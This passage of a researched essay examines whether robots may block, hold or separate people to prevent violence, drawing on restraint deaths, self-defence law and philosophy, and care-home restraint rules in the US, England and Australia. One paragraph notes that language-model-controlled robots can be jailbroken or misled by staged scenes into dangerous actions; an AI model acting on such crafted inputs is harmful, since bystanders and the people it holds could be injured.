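Restraint also frightens people. Reviews describe anger, anxiety and depression, and Baandrup and Kruse cite one that found consistent evidence of harm from seclusion and restraint, including post-traumatic stress disorder. The evidence is thin for such an old practice. For *Effects of Seclusion and Restraint in Adult Psychiatry* (2019), Chieze, Hurst and colleagues searched for studies that followed patients forward in time or tested an intervention, and 35 of 6,854 records qualified. Being held by a robot might be worse than being held by a nurse the patient knows, because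 he cannot plead with the robot. That is a guess, and a patient who hates a particular nurse might prefer the robot.

### What a machine adds

Robots are hard and heavy. Cooney and colleagues point to rigid materials, sharp edges, moving parts and batteries that could explode. They also ask whether only robots that are difficult to topple, with a wide base, a low height and a high weight, should be allowed to defend people. An adult-sized humanoid on two legs is tall and has a narrow base. If someone shoves it in a brawl, it may fall on the person it is meant to protect, and 70 kg of metal landing on a frail resident could do more harm than the punch would have. This prediction is based on the robot's build, because two-legged robots have hardly any record of intervening in real fights.

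Sensing distress is a harder problem. People who are holding someone down often mistake his distress for resistance or calm. The US Justice Department warned in 1995 of a "vicious cycle" in which weight on a person's back restricts his breathing, he struggles harder for air, and officers take the struggle for resistance. A police officer in Ava, Missouri, held a handcuffed man face down for about eight minutes and said he would not ease up until the man stopped kicking. When the man went still, the officer asked whether he was going to be calm now. Another two minutes passed before the officer realised that the man did not seem to be breathing (Associated Press' *In hundreds of deadly police encounters, officers broke multiple safety guidelines*). The scoping review *Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment* describes this change from fighting to limpness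 as a hallmark of a fatal outcome.

An engineer could easily build the same mistake into a robot. The natural way to control a hold is to press harder when the person pushes back and relax when he stops. If he is suffocating, a robot following that rule tightens its grip while he fights for air and treats his collapse as success. Wrestlers and judo fighters exhaust themselves under each other's weight without dying because, as Tyr and colleagues note, the hold ends the moment a competitor yields or the referee stops the bout. A delirious man does not yield, so the robot would have to do the referee's job by monitoring his breathing and colour while he thrashes, possibly with its own arm blocking the camera.

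A human grip weakens after a few minutes, and colleagues can tell a guard to let go, as one did in Milwaukee. A robot's motors don't tire like that, so limits on contact force help only if they also limit how long the robot presses. But in about half of the face-down deaths in the American count, officers failed to turn the person over promptly after handcuffing or otherwise controlling him, though many had been taught to. A robot could follow a release rule more reliably than most police forces if a timer made it let go after 20 seconds whatever was happening, although it would then also release a man who was still trying to stab someone.

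Being able to stop the robot does not fully solve the problem either. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In cases where someone could in principle have stopped a system that was doing physical harm but nobody did, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop it, and less often the legal authority. Even a working stop button may not protect a person the robot is holding, because an arm that freezes keeps its grip and a humanoid that loses power may collapse onto whoever is underneath. Perez similarly notes that an unnecessary emergency stop on an escalator can injure riders. A robot that holds people needs a command to release them, and designers would have to test it with a person in the robot's arms.

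### Force on the wrong person

Cooney and colleagues warn that a robot may confuse attacker and victim. By the time the robot arrives, the victim may be the one on top, or the one screaming and swinging. If the robot holds the victim, the attacker can hit someone who can no longer dodge or run. This is worse than an ordinary false alarm because the robot has made a real assault more dangerous. This is still a prediction for robots, and how often it would happen depends on their error rates. The general problem of misreading a situation is well documented among people. The journalists' investigation found officers who mistook a person's confusion in a medical emergency for defiance, which led to a string of further mistakes.

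The robot may also provoke someone who was calming down. *The Attitudes Towards the Use of Restraint and Restrictive Intervention*, a literature review on acute and frailty wards, notes that when staff restrain an agitated patient, he can become more agitated. A resident with dementia who has shouted at his neighbour and is about to sit down may well start hitting when a machine takes his arm. Nobody has good data on how often a robot would have this effect, but the risk is a reason for it to stand back when a quarrel is already fading.

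Cooney and colleagues think it would be devastating for a robot to prevent violence by keeping people apart altogether, because people need company. They add that some frightening play among children may protect against anxiety later. A school robot that separated every pair of wrestling eight-year-olds would do a small amount of harm many times a day, and would probably log each separation as a success.

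People might also set the robot off deliberately. Cooney and colleagues ask whether someone could fake an attack in front of a robot to get it to do something. For example, two teenagers could pretend that a third had hit one of them, so that the robot pins him to a wall. This is also a prediction, but a fairly safe one, since children have already obstructed and kicked robots in public, and a drunk man has attacked a Knightscope patrol robot. An attacker could also trick a robot without acting out a fight. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that robots controlled by large language models inherit those models' weakness to "jailbreaking", the use of inputs crafted to get around safety rules. The paper warns that an attacker could arrange a visual scene that leads a robot to take a dangerous action.

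Mistaken and excessive force would probably affect some groups more than others. Perlo and colleagues raise the possibility of a peacekeeping humanoid that discriminates by skin colour and injures an innocent passerby, and human restraint gives good reason to worry. Black Americans made up a third of the deaths in the journalists' count but 12% of the population. VODG's *Resource to Reduce Restrictive Practices* (2025) reports that restrictive practices in England's mental health wards disproportionately affect people from ethnic minorities, autistic people and people with a learning disability. A robot that learned from records of past restraint would learn whom staff had tended to restrain, which isn't the same as who was dangerous. The Maryland audit found that death rulings were also distorted, with medical examiners significantly less likely to rule a death a homicide if the dead person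 was Black.

Even a robot with no learned prejudice can still harm people with disabilities. Peter Asaro, whose work Cooney and colleagues review, argues that robots that intervene would need special provisions for people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill. A deaf man will not hear a spoken order to step back. If the robot treats his lack of response as refusal and moves up to the next level of intervention, it will use force on him.

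### Confinement and misplaced trust

A robot that can stand in a doorway to keep an attacker out can also keep someone in. Its owner usually decides whom it protects and from what. A controlling husband could tell it that his wife is confused and must not leave the house, or that her sister is a threat. He would not need to hack the robot, because it is designed to block doors. This scenario is still a prediction. Cooney and colleagues discuss related dangers, including criminals who use robots for robbery and assault, and victims of domestic violence who refuse a robot's help because they fear reprisals.

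Relatives and care homes already use simpler devices to confine people for their safety, and these devices sometimes kill them. Kersting and colleagues list several series of deaths among elderly people who strangled or suffocated in belts, chair restraints or bed rails, mostly in nursing homes but in at least one series also at home. Many of these people had dementia, and whoever fitted the device probably believed it would prevent a fall. A son who sets a robot to stop his mother from wandering at night may have equally good intentions. If she struggles against it, she risks the falls and fractures that *What factors contribute to the need for physical restraint in institutionalized residents* associates with struggling against ordinary restraints.

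A robot can also do harm without touching anyone, if people stay in danger because they expect it to help. The emergency button that did not work in Salt Lake Park is a documented case of such misplaced reliance. Cooney and colleagues also cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which participants in a simulated emergency followed the advice of a robot that had malfunctioned in front of them, ignoring evidence that it was wrong. A victim may well make a similar mistake by waiting for help from a robot that looks strong instead of running away while she can.

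That last step is an inference, since the experiment did not involve an attacker. Cooney and colleagues also suggest a less obvious harm. People remember things less vividly when they photograph them, so a victim who assumes the robot is recording may not look closely at her attacker. She may then be unable to identify him if the camera was pointing the other way.

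## When may anyone use force to protect another person?

Grabbing a stranger and pinning him to a wall is normally assault, but it may be lawful and even admirable if he was about to hit somebody. Philosophers and legislators have worked out in some detail when such force is justified, though nearly always for a human defender, who can be hurt, frightened and put on trial.

In English law, section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows a person to use "such force as is reasonable in the circumstances" to prevent a crime. The defender does not have to know the victim. Section 32 of the German Criminal Code permits whatever defence is necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or another person. American states word their laws differently, but most require the defender to reasonably believe that someone faces imminent unlawful force.

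These rules share most of their conditions. In the corridor example, one man has shoved another against the wall and is about to shove him again. A passer-by who wants to pull the attacker away must believe the threat is real. English courts judge the passer-by on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, so his mistake can still excuse him if the two men were rehearsing a play. Many American states also require that his belief was reasonable.

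The attack must be imminent, meaning about to happen or under way. If the first man says he will come back tomorrow with his brother, there is time to call the police. Force must also be necessary. If a shout would have stopped the second shove, the passer-by should have shouted instead of using force.

Force must also be proportionate to the harm it prevents, because even necessary force can be excessive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a woman is about to be slapped for spilling tomato juice on a carpet. She can prevent the slap only by killing her attacker with a flamethrower, so she has to accept it. German law, by contrast, does not generally weigh the attacker's injuries against the victim's. Courts step in only when the mismatch is extreme, as when someone shoots a petty thief.

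### Why the attacker's injuries count for less

Philosophers usually justify defensive harm in one of two ways. An attacker may be *liable* to the harm, meaning that he has lost his usual right against it, so he has no ground for complaint and may not fight back. Or the harm may be the *lesser evil*. In that case the person harmed keeps his right, but the defender overrides it to prevent something much worse, and probably owes him compensation.

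A defender may sometimes do more harm to a liable attacker than the attacker was threatening to do, but may knock over an innocent bystander only if the good achieved far exceeds the harm. A robot that lunges into the corridor to stop a shove must therefore meet two standards, one for the man it stops and a much stricter one for the nurse it might hit on the way.

Necessity also depends on who would be harmed, not only on how much. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan (2016) describes a victim who could save himself either by breaking the attacker's arm or by doing a smaller harm to a bystander. He thinks the victim should break the arm, because the attacker has made himself liable to that harm and the bystander has not. A robot programmed to minimise total injury would harm the bystander instead.

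### Must anyone step in?

English law allows a stranger to defend someone who is being beaten, but a stranger who watches and walks on has usually committed no crime. Parents and people responsible for the victim's care can have a duty to act. Most American states take the same approach. Vermont is one exception and can fine a person up to $100 for ignoring someone exposed to grave physical harm.

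Under article 223-6 of the French Penal Code, a person can be imprisoned for up to five years for deliberately failing to prevent an offence against someone's bodily integrity when they could have done so by acting immediately and without risk to themselves or others. In Germany, section 323c of the Criminal Code punishes failure to help in an emergency with up to a year in prison, but only if the person could reasonably be expected to help.

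For an ordinary bystander, the legal duty to rescue is mostly a duty to call for help. "Acting immediately" could include dragging an attacker off his victim, but few people can grab a violent man without risk to themselves or anyone else, so the duty will rarely extend to force. The French article also has a separate provision on helping people in danger, which expressly accepts calling for help as an alternative to personal action.

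Cooney and colleagues suggest that robots might one day have rights, duties and protections similar to those of human bystanders. If those duties followed the French rule, the exemption for risk to oneself would not apply, since damage to a robot is not injury to a person. The exemption for risk to others would remain. Because people can die under restraint, it would excuse a robot from most uses of force, but hardly ever from sending an alert.

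Many philosophers expect more of bystanders than English law requires. They treat self-defence as optional, but think that people may have to defend others when the burden on them is not excessive. This is most plausible when the victim is innocent and the attacker is to blame. Philosophers disagree much more about whether anyone must harm an innocent person as the lesser evil. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others hold that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but does not have to. Helen Frowe replies that if the bystander can save the five at no risk to himself, and killing the one is justified, the ordinary duty to rescue should apply.

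If people are excused from intervening because of what they stand to lose, a machine seems to have very little excuse. But nobody can have a duty to use force they aren't permitted to use. A robot that can't reliably tell a staged fight from a real beating, or a necessary hold from an unnecessary one, doesn't meet the conditions for permission, even if it is indifferent to its own destruction.

### Asimov's duty without limits

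Isaac Asimov's First Law, the best-known rule for robots, doesn't address when force is permitted. As The Conversation prints it, the law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm "through inaction". In the corridor, these two requirements conflict. If the robot wrenches the first man away, it may injure him, and if it does nothing, the second man gets hurt. The law has no concept of liability that would let the robot give less weight to the attacker's injury than to the victim's.

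The inaction clause has no other limits either. It covers harm that might happen next year as well as imminent harm, and a slap as much as a stabbing. It applies whether or not the person in danger wants help. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* gives the example of an elderly person who would rather risk a fall than live under constant monitoring. The First Law would forbid a robot to let her go for a steep walk, and would allow it to lock the door to stop her.

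Designers could drop the absolute prohibition and have the robot compare harms. In a Robohub article (2015), a roboticist describes an "Asimovian" robot that, according to the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, implements consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter. Comparing harms would end the robot's deadlock in the corridor. But unless its designers also told it who had forfeited which rights, it would make the mistake in McMahan's example and injure the bystander to spare the attacker's arm.

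An article in The Conversation by a University of Hertfordshire researcher proposes a different replacement. Robots should preserve people's "empowerment", roughly their ability to affect what happens around them. Restraining someone reduces his empowerment for a while, and injuring him badly may destroy it. This handles the locked door well and explains why a short hold could be better than letting a man cripple someone. But when a robot must limit one person's freedom to keep another safe, it still needs a reason to hold the attacker and not the victim, and empowerment alone doesn't provide one.

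### A defender with no life to lose

Suppose the man in the corridor reaches into his jacket. A police officer who waits to see what he takes out may be killed before she can respond, and American law allows for this. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) explains that courts judge police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, who often has to decide in a split second. Courts have deferred heavily to officers who said they feared for their lives, even when the fear was mistaken. Joh points out that a robot feels no fear, and asks whether its permission to use force should be narrower.

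There is a good argument that a robot should face stricter limits on using force than a person does. The philosophers Joanna Mary Firth and Jonathan Quong hold that even a blameworthy attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm when others can avoid harming him without much burden to themselves. For a person, that might mean stepping aside. A robot can also stand still and take several blows from a hammer, with only repairs to pay for. The international-relations blog Duck of Minerva makes a related point about remote-controlled police robots, whose operators are away from the scene and so aren't under pressure to shoot before being shot.

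But waiting is low-risk only while the robot itself is the target. If the man is reaching for a knife to use on someone else, every second the robot waits puts that person at greater risk. On this argument, then, the robot has a strong reason to put its own body in the way and almost no reason to hurt anyone to protect itself. The argument is much weaker when the robot cannot get between the two people.

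The same moral rules can apply to robots and people. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, notes that the constitutional test for police force generally stays the same whether the weapon is a robot or a gun. The same test can still give different answers, because whether force is necessary depends on what the defender can do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert could knock out an attacker harmlessly with a karate chop, but a victim who knows no karate may still need a rougher method. A robot with a siren and a padded body has gentle options that a frightened pensioner lacks, and it should have to use them.

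It may also matter why a gentler option is missing. Philosophers discuss a victim who destroys his own Taser, or deliberately leaves it at home when he expects trouble, and then has to shoot his attacker. Many would say that he can't plead necessity. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that leaves out a loudspeaker to save money should not be able to justify its robot breaking someone's wrist by saying that the robot couldn't shout.

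A stronger claim is that a robot may use force only to defend others. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, says in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that "a robot has no right to self-defense." San Francisco's abandoned plan for lethal police robots, quoted in Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, had a similar limit. It referred to an imminent risk to the lives of officers or members of the public, and did not mention the robot's survival.

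Joh agrees that this follows if robots are merely property, but she is less sure that they are, and suggests that a robot might use proportionate non-lethal force to avoid being destroyed. A better reason to allow an exception is that destroying the robot may expose someone else to harm. If a robot is standing in a doorway between a man with a hammer and the woman he wants to attack, he can reach her by smashing it. Philosophers discuss a parallel case in which an attacker would only break a rescuer's finger, but the injury would stop her from saving another person's life. She may plausibly use more force than protecting her finger alone would justify. The robot's justification likewise comes entirely from protecting the woman, and it ends once she has escaped.

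If the robot has seized the wrong man, he may fight back. When a human defender makes an honest mistake, philosophers disagree about how much force the innocent person may use against her. A robot has no life or bodily safety to weigh against his, so he may presumably break its arm to get free. But the software could misclassify his struggling as evidence that he was violent from the start.

### Can software be reasonable?

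Even a robot that accepts any amount of damage must decide what is reasonable, and the law offers little help to a programmer. Joh quotes the US Supreme Court's remark that judges must "slosh" through a "factbound morass" when assessing police force, and the Court has avoided giving an exclusive list of factors.

Asaro thinks this is a reason not to build such machines. His *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!* (2016) calls the choice of whether and how to build violence into a robot's dealings with people the "deadly design problem". He writes that software might be able to recognise raised hands, but that implementing the legal guidelines on force involves many subtler difficulties. His companion paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, lists people whom police should treat with special consideration, including pregnant women and people in a medical emergency. A robot programmed with the rule on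 proportionality could still apply it wrongly if it failed to detect that the woman it was pushing was pregnant.

He asks robotics researchers to observe a moratorium on designing any system that uses "violent and lethal force against humans". The moratorium probably doesn't cover a robot that only blocks. A robot that grips people is harder to classify, because a grip can kill even when nobody intended violence.

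Sean Welsh, a philosopher who has also worked in software development, argues in *Ethics and Security Automata* (2018) that machines can pass "reasonable person" tests and follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. His doctoral thesis, *Exploratory moral code*, shows how one might start. He borrows a method from software engineering, in which programmers define a set of test cases with agreed answers, then write code until it passes them. In his program, features of a situation trigger duties. When two duties clash, the program ranks the possible outcomes using categories of human interest that include fairness, autonomy and basic physical needs.

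In the podcast interview *The Good Robot*, Bartneck (2020) asked Welsh how a robot could cope with ambiguous laws. Welsh replied that the reasonable person fills the gaps between statutes and that reproducing this in AI would be "extraordinarily difficult". But he expected a solution within 40 or 50 years, and compared the task to finding longitude at sea, which people dismissed as impossible until the eighteenth century. He breaks vague concepts into simple questions. For example, instead of asking whether someone is innocent, the robot could ask whether that person knowingly took on the risk.

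That timetable now looks slow for the reasoning part, since current language models can discuss such written cases at length. But Welsh's method assumes "all things represented", meaning that the machine receives a report containing every relevant fact. A robot in a corridor would have to produce that report itself, and much of the difficulty Asaro describes lies in doing so. A robot could therefore pass all of Welsh's tests and still grab the wrong person.

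A test score shows how often the software agrees with the answer key, whereas a court has to decide whether a particular use of force was reasonable in the circumstances. Someone also has to write the answer key, and Welsh told Bartneck that the real challenge is getting people to agree on what is ethical, although he thinks they agree more than ethicists tend to admit.

Others want much more automation. MacIntosh (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the rule of law requires us to automate its enforcement, because designers can build machines without human biases and other failings. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, recommend robots as a way to reduce police misconduct by limiting face-to-face encounters. A machine without a temper would avoid some of the worst human uses of force, but it could still misjudge a situation.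 For holding or separating people, Asaro's caution seems better supported than MacIntosh's confidence. Welsh's test cases are still useful, because a robot that fails on a written description will not do better in a real situation.

### An attacker who is not to blame

In a care home, a woman with dementia mistakes the man in the next chair for a burglar and starts hitting him with her walking stick. Michael Otsuka holds that people are morally responsible for a threat only if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger. The woman does not meet these conditions, so on his account she keeps her rights, and the man may do no more to her than to an innocent bystander. On Thomson's account she is liable anyway, because she will violate the man's right not to be harmed unless someone stops her.

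There are also intermediate positions. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan, 2016) counts some attackers with cognitive impairments as minimally responsible, meaning they bear some responsibility but not enough to be blameworthy. *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* (Steinhoff, 2015) holds that innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary force, while guilty ones also lose some protection against unnecessary force.

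The choice between these theories matters mainly when the defender can save the victim only by killing or maiming the attacker. It hardly matters if the robot can catch the stick or hold the woman's arm for a few seconds, because even if she has kept all her rights, a brief hold is a far smaller evil than a fractured skull. But the robot can't discount her injuries as it could a mugger's, so the harm it prevents must be much greater than the harm it risks. For example, it would be wrong to grip her fragile wrist if she were hitting the man with a rolled-up newspaper.

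It would usually be better for the robot to put an arm in the way of the stick and help the man out of his chair. German courts similarly expect a person attacked by a child or someone obviously mentally ill to try to get away or fend off the blows before striking back. The man himself may have more latitude than the robot. Some philosophers think people may give extra weight to their own lives, or the lives of those close to them, and may therefore harm even a blameless attacker. A robot has no life or family of its own to favour, and it is disputed whether the man could pass his permission on to it.

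### Two people who are both fighting

Now suppose that the robot comes round a corner and finds two men punching each other. If one of them is using necessary force to defend himself, he is not liable to any force, and a third party may intervene only on his side. If the robot held him, it would be helping his attacker. But if the attacker has given up and the defender keeps punching, his force is no longer necessary and he has become the attacker. The security guard in the Amsterdam footage did this when he kicked the customer who was on the ground.

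A robot that sees who threw the first punch may still not know whom it may defend. In one philosophical example, Enemy insults Rival's mother because he wants Rival to attack him. Kimberly Ferzan argues that Rival may not punch Enemy, but that Enemy may not defend himself either, because he deliberately provoked the attack. Jonas Haeg thinks it matters more whether Enemy could foresee that the insult would undermine Rival's self-control. A robot that arrived ten seconds late and missed the insult would have no way to know what Enemy intended or could foresee, and a person probably wouldn't either.

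If the robot does not know who started the fight, it can choose an action that depends less on the answer. This favours blocking and separating over holding, because moving two men a few metres apart does the innocent one very little harm, whereas pinning him takes away his defence. Separating them isn't perfectly neutral, since one of the men may have a knife or a friend behind the robot. If both men are equally at fault and moving either would end the fight, necessity favours moving the one whom the robot is less likely to injure. That may well be the bigger, steadier man, even if he is losing.

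### A victim who does not want help

Suppose a woman whose partner is hitting her tells the robot to stay out of it. Several philosophers think a valid refusal removes a third party's permission to use force on her behalf. Some say the right of defence belongs to her, and a third party may exercise it only if she shares it. Others object to forcing a benefit on someone who has turned it down. Sceptics reply that her refusal alone doesn't decide whether force is permitted, because her life has value whatever she wants, or because wrongdoing is worth preventing for its own sake.

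In practice, much depends on whether her refusal is valid. She may have refused because her partner is standing over her, or because she knows what he will do once the robot has gone. A refusal made out of fear is weak evidence of what she wants, but a robot that treats every refusal as coerced is in effect following Asimov's inaction clause, and will act to prevent harm whatever she says. Blocking her partner is less intrusive than pinning him, and it might give her enough room to leave or to repeat her refusal without his hand on her arm. Calling the police uses no force, but it can still put her in danger later.

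The woman's refusal of help applies only to herself. Philosophers discuss a father who is beating his five adult children, four of whom competently refuse help while one asks for it. Most think it is permissible to stop him, because the four cannot refuse help on the fifth's behalf. If a small child is within reach of the woman's partner, the robot may protect the child even if she has refused help for herself.

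## What do care-home rules say about blocking or holding a resident?

A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to refuse a robot's help or agree to being held by one. Care-home staff already face a similar problem when they restrict the movement of people who cannot consent, as they sometimes do. The United States, England and Australia each have rules about when staff may do this, and those rules are the closest existing guidance for a robot in a care home.

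### How often residents attack each other

In a 2016 study of American nursing homes, Mark Lachs and colleagues found that 20.2% of residents were involved in aggression with another resident within one month. Pillemer, Teresi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Prevalence of Resident-to-Resident Aggression in Assisted Living*, used much the same method in assisted living facilities, where residents are usually more mobile and less confused than in nursing homes. They studied 930 residents of 14 facilities in New York State by interviewing residents and care staff, giving staff slips to fill in whenever they saw an incident, and keeping researchers in each building for two to three months.

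In one month, 15.2% of these residents were involved in aggression. Most of it was verbal, but 4.4% were involved in physical aggression, such as hitting, pushing, biting or throwing things. Smaller homes may well have lower rates, because the researchers chose larger facilities with memory care units, which specialise in dementia. Within those units, 22.5% of residents were involved in aggression, compared with 10.3% elsewhere.

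The facilities' own incident reports identified only 11 of the 217 residents involved in aggression over a year. A manager who consulted only those reports would see little need for a robot, and an engineer who trained one on them would have very few examples.

Surveys of staff also suggest that aggression is common. Botngård, Eide and colleagues surveyed nursing staff in 100 randomly selected homes for *Resident-to-resident aggression in Norwegian nursing homes* (2020). Nearly 90% had seen at least one incident in the past year, according to *Relatives’ experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes*. Yan, Lai and colleagues surveyed 800 care workers in Hong Kong for *Implications of Resident and Environmental Characteristics on Resident-to-Resident Aggression* (2023). All of them had witnessed verbal aggression, and 11.8% had witnessed physical violence. These figures count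 witnesses, so several people may have reported the same incident.

### The United States: restraint needs a medical reason

Federal rules give nursing-home residents the right to be free from physical restraints that staff impose for discipline or convenience and that the residents' medical symptoms do not require (42 CFR 483.10). If a home uses restraint, 42 CFR 483.12, *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation*, requires it to choose the least restrictive option for the shortest time and to keep reassessing the need for it.

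The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible for these rules, tells inspectors how to apply them. CMS (2025) counts any device, material or "manual method" as a physical restraint if it is attached or adjacent to the resident's body, the resident cannot easily remove it, and it restricts the resident's movement or access to his own body. "Easily" means on purpose and in the same way that staff applied it.

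A practice can be a restraint whatever the staff intend. A beanbag chair is a restraint if the resident can't get out of it, and so is an ordinary chair placed so close to a wall that he can't stand up. An alarm that sounds whenever he moves can also be one, if he sits still for fear of setting it off. A robot that scolded a resident each time he stood up might therefore restrain him without touching him. The inspector makes the final decision, and CMS's *Physical Restraints*, an inspection form, makes clear that a home cannot avoid the rules by recording that a practice is not a restraint.

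A medical symptom can be psychological, so aggression caused by dementia could qualify as a reason for restraint. Convenience cannot justify restraint, and CMS's warning signs of it include staff who are too busy to watch a resident and too few staff on a shift. The homes most interested in buying a robot are presumably short of staff, so restraint by a robot there could look like restraint for convenience.

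A resident or his representative can refuse restraint, and can withdraw consent at any time, but neither can demand it. If a daughter asks the home to have a robot keep her father in his chair, the home must still find a medical symptom that requires restraint and involve a practitioner in the decision.

Normally a practitioner orders a restraint before staff use it. When a resident is physically attacking others, staff may act first but must obtain the order during the restraint or immediately afterwards. They may use restraint only as a last resort, and they must monitor the resident directly throughout and stop as soon as the imminent danger ends. They must also notify the resident's representative immediately and look for a cause of the behavior, such as pain, an infection or delirium. Staff must record what the resident was doing, what else they tried and how the resident responded.

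### England: the harm must be to the person restrained

Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects carers from being sued or prosecuted for acts of care towards someone who lacks the capacity to decide for himself. According to Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s5*, the carer must first take reasonable steps to establish whether he lacks capacity, and must then reasonably believe that he does and that the act is in his best interests. Nobody has to consent for him. But if he has given someone a lasting power of attorney, or a court has appointed a deputy, section 5 does not authorise the carer to override a decision that person makes within their authority.

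Section 6 limits this protection when the carer restrains him. It defines restraint as any restriction of his liberty of movement, whether or not he resists, or any use or threat of force to make him do something he is resisting. A robot that says "sit down or I will hold your arms" to a man who refuses to sit is therefore restraining him, even if it never touches him.

The carer keeps her protection only if she reasonably believes that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person she is restraining. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. The official notes to the Act give the example of pulling someone away from a road. Pulling one resident off another is not covered if only the second resident is in danger.

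Restraining an attacker sometimes protects him too, because his victim may hit back. If a home justifies restraint this way, the restraint has to be in proportion to the danger he faces, which is very small if he weighs 90 kg and is hitting a frail woman in a wheelchair.

English carers can still use reasonable force under the general law of defending others. BSDGB's *Law Relating to Restraints*, a training body's summary, states that staff may restrain a service user to prevent harm to others and might breach their duty of care if they fail to do so. However, the statute written for people who lack capacity does not settle the case that matters most here, which is restraining one person to protect another.

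Sections 5 and 6 have no exception for emergencies and hardly need one, since they do not require an order or anyone's consent beforehand. They also do not set out how to monitor someone during restraint or what to record. Those duties come from other regulations and the home's own policies.

### Australia: five kinds of restrictive practice

Australia has the most detailed rules of the three countries, and the newest. Its current aged care law took effect in November 2025. Under the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), there are five restrictive practices: chemical, environmental, mechanical and physical restraint, and seclusion. Each definition depends on the "primary purpose of influencing" the resident's behaviour, and each practice except chemical restraint is something a robot could do without drugs:

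- Environmental restraint restricts a resident's free access to any part of his surroundings.
- Mechanical restraint uses a device to prevent, restrict or subdue his movement.
- Physical restraint uses physical force for the same end.
- Seclusion confines him alone in a room or space that he cannot leave, or that he is led to believe he may not leave.

The definition of physical restraint excludes a carer reflexively using her hands to guide someone away from harm, if this is a reasonable exercise of care.

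Unlike section 6 of the English Act, the Australian rules expressly allow restraint to prevent harm to other people. In residential care homes, restraint must be a last resort, proportionate to the risk, and as mild and brief as possible. The resident must give informed consent, or a substitute decision-maker must do so if the resident lacks capacity. The consent must cover how long and how often the home will use the restraint, and what it is meant to achieve.

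State law helps determine who can consent to restrictive practices on a resident's behalf. QLS Proctor's *Restrictive practices in aged care* (2026) describes two decisions by a Queensland tribunal. In 2022, the tribunal appointed a guardian to consent for one resident, with conditions. In 2026, it found that an attorney could consent for a resident who had appointed them for personal matters.

The home can restrain a resident without consent or a prior plan only while an emergency lasts. It must still keep the restraint proportionate and as short as possible. Staff must watch for distress, harm and changes in mood. As soon as practicable, the home must tell the substitute decision-maker and record the behaviour, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for the restraint. It must also record in the resident's behaviour support plan when each use began, how long it lasted and who was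 involved.

Under the Australian Government's rules, before a resident is restrained by any means other than medication, a health practitioner who knows him from day to day must have assessed him as a risk and judged the restraint necessary. In an emergency, the paperwork for this assessment can be done later, but the rules do not waive the assessment itself. Read literally, they would stop a care assistant alone on a night shift from grabbing the arm of a resident who was attacking someone, if no practitioner had assessed him. A regulator would probably not punish her for doing so. But a home that plans to have a robot patrol its corridors has weeks to get the assessment done beforehand.

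### One corridor, three acts

Suppose a man with dementia has struck a woman in a care-home corridor and is raising his hand again. A robot beside them could stand in his way, close a door between them or hold his wrists. The table shows how the three sets of rules would probably classify each act. None of the rules was written for robots, so an inspector or a court could reasonably disagree with these classifications.

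| Robot's act | US nursing home | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in his way but leaves him room to turn back | Probably not restraint | Restraint if it limits where he can go | Probably not restraint if it briefly redirects him |
| Closes a door between them | Possibly involuntary seclusion | Restraint | Seclusion if he is alone and can't get out; otherwise possibly environmental restraint |
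| Holds his wrists | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |

Blocking is the easiest act to justify in all three countries. In an American care home, the robot is adjacent to the man's body, but he can turn round and walk off, so it hardly restricts his movement. If it backs him against a wall, though, it works like the chair that a resident cannot get out of. A designer might try to avoid the definition by making the robot give way when the man pushes it, but then it won't stop him from reaching the woman. It may still distract him long enough for a nurse to arrive.

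In Australia, ARIIA's *Restrictive practices* explains that redirecting a resident or warning him of harm is not restraint, and a brief block is similar. If the robot is still blocking the corridor after twenty minutes, it is restricting his access to part of his home. In England, the block may count as restraint straight away, without the protection of section 5 if only the woman is in danger. But merely standing in front of someone is rarely unlawful, so the block would seldom need that protection.

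Closing the door to block a resident may cause more legal trouble than holding him, even though it looks gentler. American nursing homes may not use involuntary seclusion, which *Tag F603*, part of the CMS guidance, defines as separating a resident from other residents or from his room, or confining him to his room, against his will or his representative's. Under the same guidance, if behaviour escalates until staff must intervene at once, the home must immediately consult the resident's physician and representative, and supervise the residents, which a robot that shuts the door and leaves would fail to do.

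CMS's *State Operations Manual* gives another example, in which a resident in a wheelchair insulted a nurse aide, who wheeled him into an unused shower room and waited outside until he was quiet. This counts as involuntary seclusion even though it happened only once and he was not hurt. Australia's definition of seclusion includes cases where nobody helps the resident to leave, so an unlocked door may not be enough to avoid it. If a resident can't work the handle, the robot has to open the door for him. If the robot stands beside the door in a forbidding way, it may imply that he isn't allowed out.

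Holding his wrists is restraint under all three sets of rules. In an American home, staff would need a practitioner's order at once and would have to watch him directly until the robot let go. In Australia, the home could rely on the emergency exception, then inform his decision-maker and update his plan. If his attacks are predictable, though, the home will struggle to justify calling the next one an emergency, and should get consent for whatever it intends the robot to do. In England, the home would have to justify the hold as reasonable force to protect the woman.

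Moving the woman instead suits English law much better. If she also lacks capacity and the robot steers her out of reach, she is both the person restrained and the person protected, as section 6 requires. A carer who did this would have a good claim to protection under section 5. Moving her is also likely to be safer than gripping a frightened man, because people can die under restraint. It may feel unfair to make the victim leave, but the man is not to blame for the attack.

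### Preventing the attack

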